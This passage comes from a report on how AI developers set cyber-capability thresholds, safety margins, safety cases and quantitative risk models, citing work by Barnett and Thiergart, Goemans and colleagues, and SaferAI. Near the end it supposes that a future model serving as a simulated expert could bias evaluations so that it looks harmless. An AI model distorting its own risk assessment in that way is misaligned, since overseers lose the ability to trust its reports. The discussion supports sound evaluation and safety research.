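The margin also has to cover progress between tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe the "safety buffer" on which several early company frameworks relied. The developer looks for a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and tests often enough to see it in time. For a time horizon, the indicator could be

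indicator = capability threshold / (g × 2^(m / d))

where g is the factor by which the test understates the horizon, m is the number of months until the next test is complete and any new safeguards are working, and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose a developer regards an 8-hour horizon as dangerous and needs four months. With AISI's factor of seven and its 4.7-month doubling time, the indicator should be about 38 minutes. The 8 hours and the four months are invented.

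Barnett and Thiergart identify two ways the buffer can fail. First, the gap between the milder ability and the dangerous one may be shorter than the time between tests. Something like this happened on Irregular's hardest private challenges, where scores jumped within a few months. More frequent tests help with this problem. Second, the two abilities may appear together, in which case more frequent tests don't help because there is no warning to detect. A developer can partly protect itself by watching several different abilities, any of which might appear before the dangerous one.

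A better scaffold can also suddenly use up a margin. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the cases. With a scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A developer that had allowed for the first score to double would have left far too small a margin. The example is old and comes from one test, so it shows how large the gap can be but is not an estimate of its usual size.

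A verdict of "not capable" should therefore expire. The developer should retest when it trains the model further, gives it new tools, or lets users run it with more computing power, or when an outsider publishes a much better scaffold. It need not repeat every test each time, and could start with the tasks the model came close to completing, because those results are most likely to change. If the margin allows for four months of progress, the developer should also retest within four months even when nothing obvious has changed.

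A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a larger margin, because the margin must cover every improvement in scaffolds for as long as people use the model. A developer that keeps the weights private has an advantage, because its testers can retrain the model or remove its refusals and most attackers cannot. Barnett and Thiergart warn that theft of the weights would end this advantage.

### Would every new model be over the line?

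One objection to margins this wide is that every new model would exceed the indicator. In the example above, the strongest models' measured horizon of 2 hours is already more than three times the 38-minute indicator. If every release counts as dangerous, the indicator no longer distinguishes between releases. Staff may come to treat the safeguards as a formality, and defenders may lose access to each new model when it would be most useful.

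But in this example, if those models' true horizon is 14 hours, they exceed the 8-hour threshold even without the margin, so the low indicator correctly flags them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a measured horizon of 16 minutes, would have stayed below the indicator. Someone who thinks the newest models are harmless should argue for a higher capability threshold instead of a test that misses them.

A developer can also justify a narrower margin by testing better. If it used a budget large enough to remove the sevenfold error, the indicator would rise from 38 minutes to about 4.4 hours. This gives the developer a reason to pay for larger budgets and outside scaffolds. It would have no such reason if a weak test were enough to clear a model.

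Crossing an indicator does not have to trigger the strictest safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks have tiers that require action well before the risk becomes intolerable. The lowest tier might require only more testing and closer monitoring. A higher tier might require users to prove their identity, as most professional defenders could, before doing advanced security work.

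The objection still partly applies to the most capable models. Once every leading model is above the highest threshold, a developer cannot use that threshold to decide which models need more protection or how much is enough. To decide that, the developer has to estimate harm.

### Requiring proof of absence

Many threshold policies treat a model as safe until a test shows that it has the dangerous ability. A stricter policy requires the developer to show that the ability is absent. OpenAI moved some way towards this when it applied safeguards because it could not rule a capability out. Tests give only a lower bound on ability, so requiring literal proof of absence would block every release. The stricter policy becomes workable if the developer states how much doubt it will accept, such as the 4.8% above, and must justify its estimate.

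A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries have long used them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted one for cyberattacks at a time when developers could still plausibly argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. It runs in four steps:

1. State the claim, which is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
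2. Choose risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without security training who finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.
3. Choose tasks that stand in for the skills the attacker would need, such as CTFs, and explain why they are good substitutes.
4. Test the model alone and with people, and show that it does not raise the attacker to the level of the next tier, in this case a cybersecurity apprentice.

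The developer also has to list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Every weakness of cyber evaluations could go on that list, so the format makes them harder to forget. The list would not show how much each weakness matters. Goemans and colleagues described the acceptable level of risk in words because they thought a number would suggest a precision that nobody could achieve.

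The template starts with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That reasoning is questionable, because a model might be poor at guiding a novice through an attack, which takes patience and clear explanations, but still save an expert weeks of work on an exploit.

Goemans and colleagues also separated familiar attacks from new kinds that nobody can list in advance. For the new kinds, they relied on monitoring after release and a written procedure for revising the case. This is sensible for a model the developer can still withdraw, though monitoring finds an attack only after it has begun.

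This argument no longer works for the leading models. OpenAI can no longer say that GPT-6 Astra lacks dangerous cyber abilities, so in a safety case it has to argue that the safeguards would stop people from using them. The template still suits smaller models, as long as the developer tests them with current scaffolds.

### Estimating risk with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each one depends on the ones that point to it. Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to decide when AI has raised cyber risk to an intolerable level. Building one takes four steps:

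1. Break the threshold into quantities that someone could measure or estimate, such as how convincing AI-written messages are.
2. Give each quantity a few possible states and draw arrows between those that affect one another.
3. Fill in the probabilities from test results, records of attacks and expert opinion.
4. Calculate the probability of the harmful outcome, and repeat the calculation whenever new evidence arrives.

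The earlier calculation about 1,000 models is a very small network. One box is whether the model has the capability, the other is the test result, and the arrow between them gives the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A network can therefore show a test's errors, which a fixed cut-off does not show.

Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, citing a study in which 54% of people clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that half of phishing messages are AI-written, that 70% of organisations have strong email filters, and that 5% of messages get past a strong filter and 60% past a weak one. Then 21.5% of messages arrive, the average click rate is 33%, and about 7% of all messages sent lead to a click.

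If the share of AI-written messages rises to 90%, the chance of a click rises to about 11%. If 90% of organisations then install strong filters, it falls to about 5%, which is lower than at the start even though attackers are using AI more. A threshold based only on the model's writing skill would not reflect that improvement. The network can also be used to work backwards from a click to its likely cause. In the original case, learning that someone clicked raises the probability that the message was AI-written from 50% to about 82%. The example assumes that filters stop AI-written and human-written messages equally well, and anyone building a real network would have to check this.

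An expert's estimate can be combined with data by counting it as a set number of observations. If an estimate of 20% counts as ten attempts with two successes, and 30 real attempts later produce 12 successes, the combined estimate is (2 + 12) / (10 + 30), or 35%. The expert's estimate has little effect when data are plentiful, but when there are none, which is common for AI-enabled attacks, the combined estimate is just the expert's guess.

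Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Some of the available data come from industry reports, whose publishers may overstate a threat to increase demand for protection. There is no standard way to turn an evaluation result into a probability. A network can calculate exactly what follows if a CTF score of 90% means a 40% chance of breaking into a company, but somebody has to estimate the 40% first. No calculation can settle how much risk society should tolerate.

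### Turning benchmark scores into expected losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to supply such numbers. The work comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. There are nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.
2. Describe each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
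3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose test scores that indicate what AI can do. The study uses Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones.
6. Draw many random samples from the experts' ranges to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

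The main example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, the study assumes ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance of success, and about $0.8 million in damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as getting in, gaining further privileges and encrypting the files. If the experts' estimates for the nine uncertain stages were each 10% too high, the product would be about 2.4 times what it should be.

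The method can add an estimate of expected losses, with and without safeguards, to a capability threshold. In an invented example, AI raises the number of attempts to 300 and the chance of success to 10%. Expected losses would then reach $240 million, $138 million more than without AI. If safeguards kept nine in ten groups from using the AI, the extra loss would fall to about $14 million. A developer could compare that reduction with the cost of the safeguards. Murray and colleagues leave out the effect of safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the model, because safeguards were still easy to get around when they wrote.

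The estimates also leave out how defenders would respond, including with AI, so they cannot yet show what defenders lose when a developer restricts a model, which is half of what the developer has to weigh.

Saturation affects these estimates as directly as it affects a threshold. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that models had not yet mastered, and their scale ends at a model that reliably does every task. Four months after they published, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. The study uses Cybench results to estimate several factors, including the attacker's chance of moving through the victim's network. For those factors, Mythos Preview and every stronger model since would get the same estimate. The estimated loss is then a lower bound, as the test score is.

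The scale also assumes that a model masters tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result then available came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which solved five tasks. In the study's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Murray and colleagues placed the model on the scale by adding up those ranks, which gave 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to do tasks 1 to 14. This credited it with twelve tasks it had not solved and left out three harder ones it had solved.

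Some links between benchmarks and factors are even weaker. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate whether victims will pay a ransom, reasoning that its cryptography tasks may indicate how well attackers would encrypt the files. They acknowledge that the fit is poor.

Most of the study's numbers are judgements. Nine human experts each made 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large.

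The simulated experts also predicted that AI at the level of late 2025 would reduce the harm from top state spies, because unreliable tools would get in their way. They lowered several factors slightly, which together had a large effect on the total. Part of that effect came from how they stated their uncertainty, which lowered the averages. The human experts had lapses too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They suggest using them to compare risks and see where experts disagree, which is the right use for them at present.

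### Could risk estimates replace thresholds?

In September 2026, several researchers behind the two approaches jointly published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). It draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and many of its criticisms apply to the researchers' own earlier work.

AI skills tend to improve together, so an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Risk models, however, commonly assume that their quantities are independent. If an attack has nine stages, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 13% of the time when the stages are independent and 80% of the time when the same underlying skill decides them all. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous one, but that is hard to estimate well. Modelling the dependence between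 every pair of quantities is also hard, since ten quantities form 45 pairs.

Using AI models as experts is circular, because the system estimating the danger is of the same kind as the one being assessed. In SaferAI's study, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied both the Cybench score for the best AI of the time and the simulated experts' opinions of what such a score meant. A future model could bias both to appear harmless.

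Nobody can check the models' final estimates against outcomes, either, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. The workshop paper suggests checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could compare the results of an uplift study with what the experts had predicted. They could also vary each input to see which guesses change the final estimate most.

For thresholds, the most important criticism is that the nine scenarios cover only some of the ways AI could help an attacker, so their total probably understates the risk. An estimate that is too low cannot show that the risk is below a limit, though it can still show which safeguard prevents the most harm if the errors affect the options in similar ways. Jackson and colleagues conclude that setting a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while choosing between safeguards may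 not.

They also recommend building several models with different structures. If two models disagree about total losses but both rank identity checks above usage limits, a developer can act on the ranking. If they disagree about the ranking, the developer learns which assumption it needs to test. This is more useful than adding detail to a single model, because detail based on poor data can make an estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

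Keeping the risk models up to date is difficult in practice. The workshop's participants generally wanted new evidence, not just the calendar, to trigger a review. Such evidence could be a much stronger AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. But a round of expert estimates can take weeks or months, and AI may improve substantially in that time. A developer therefore still needs an indicator threshold that it can check within days. It can use the slower risk estimate to decide how low to set that threshold and which safeguards should follow, and include both in a safety case for outsiders to challenge.
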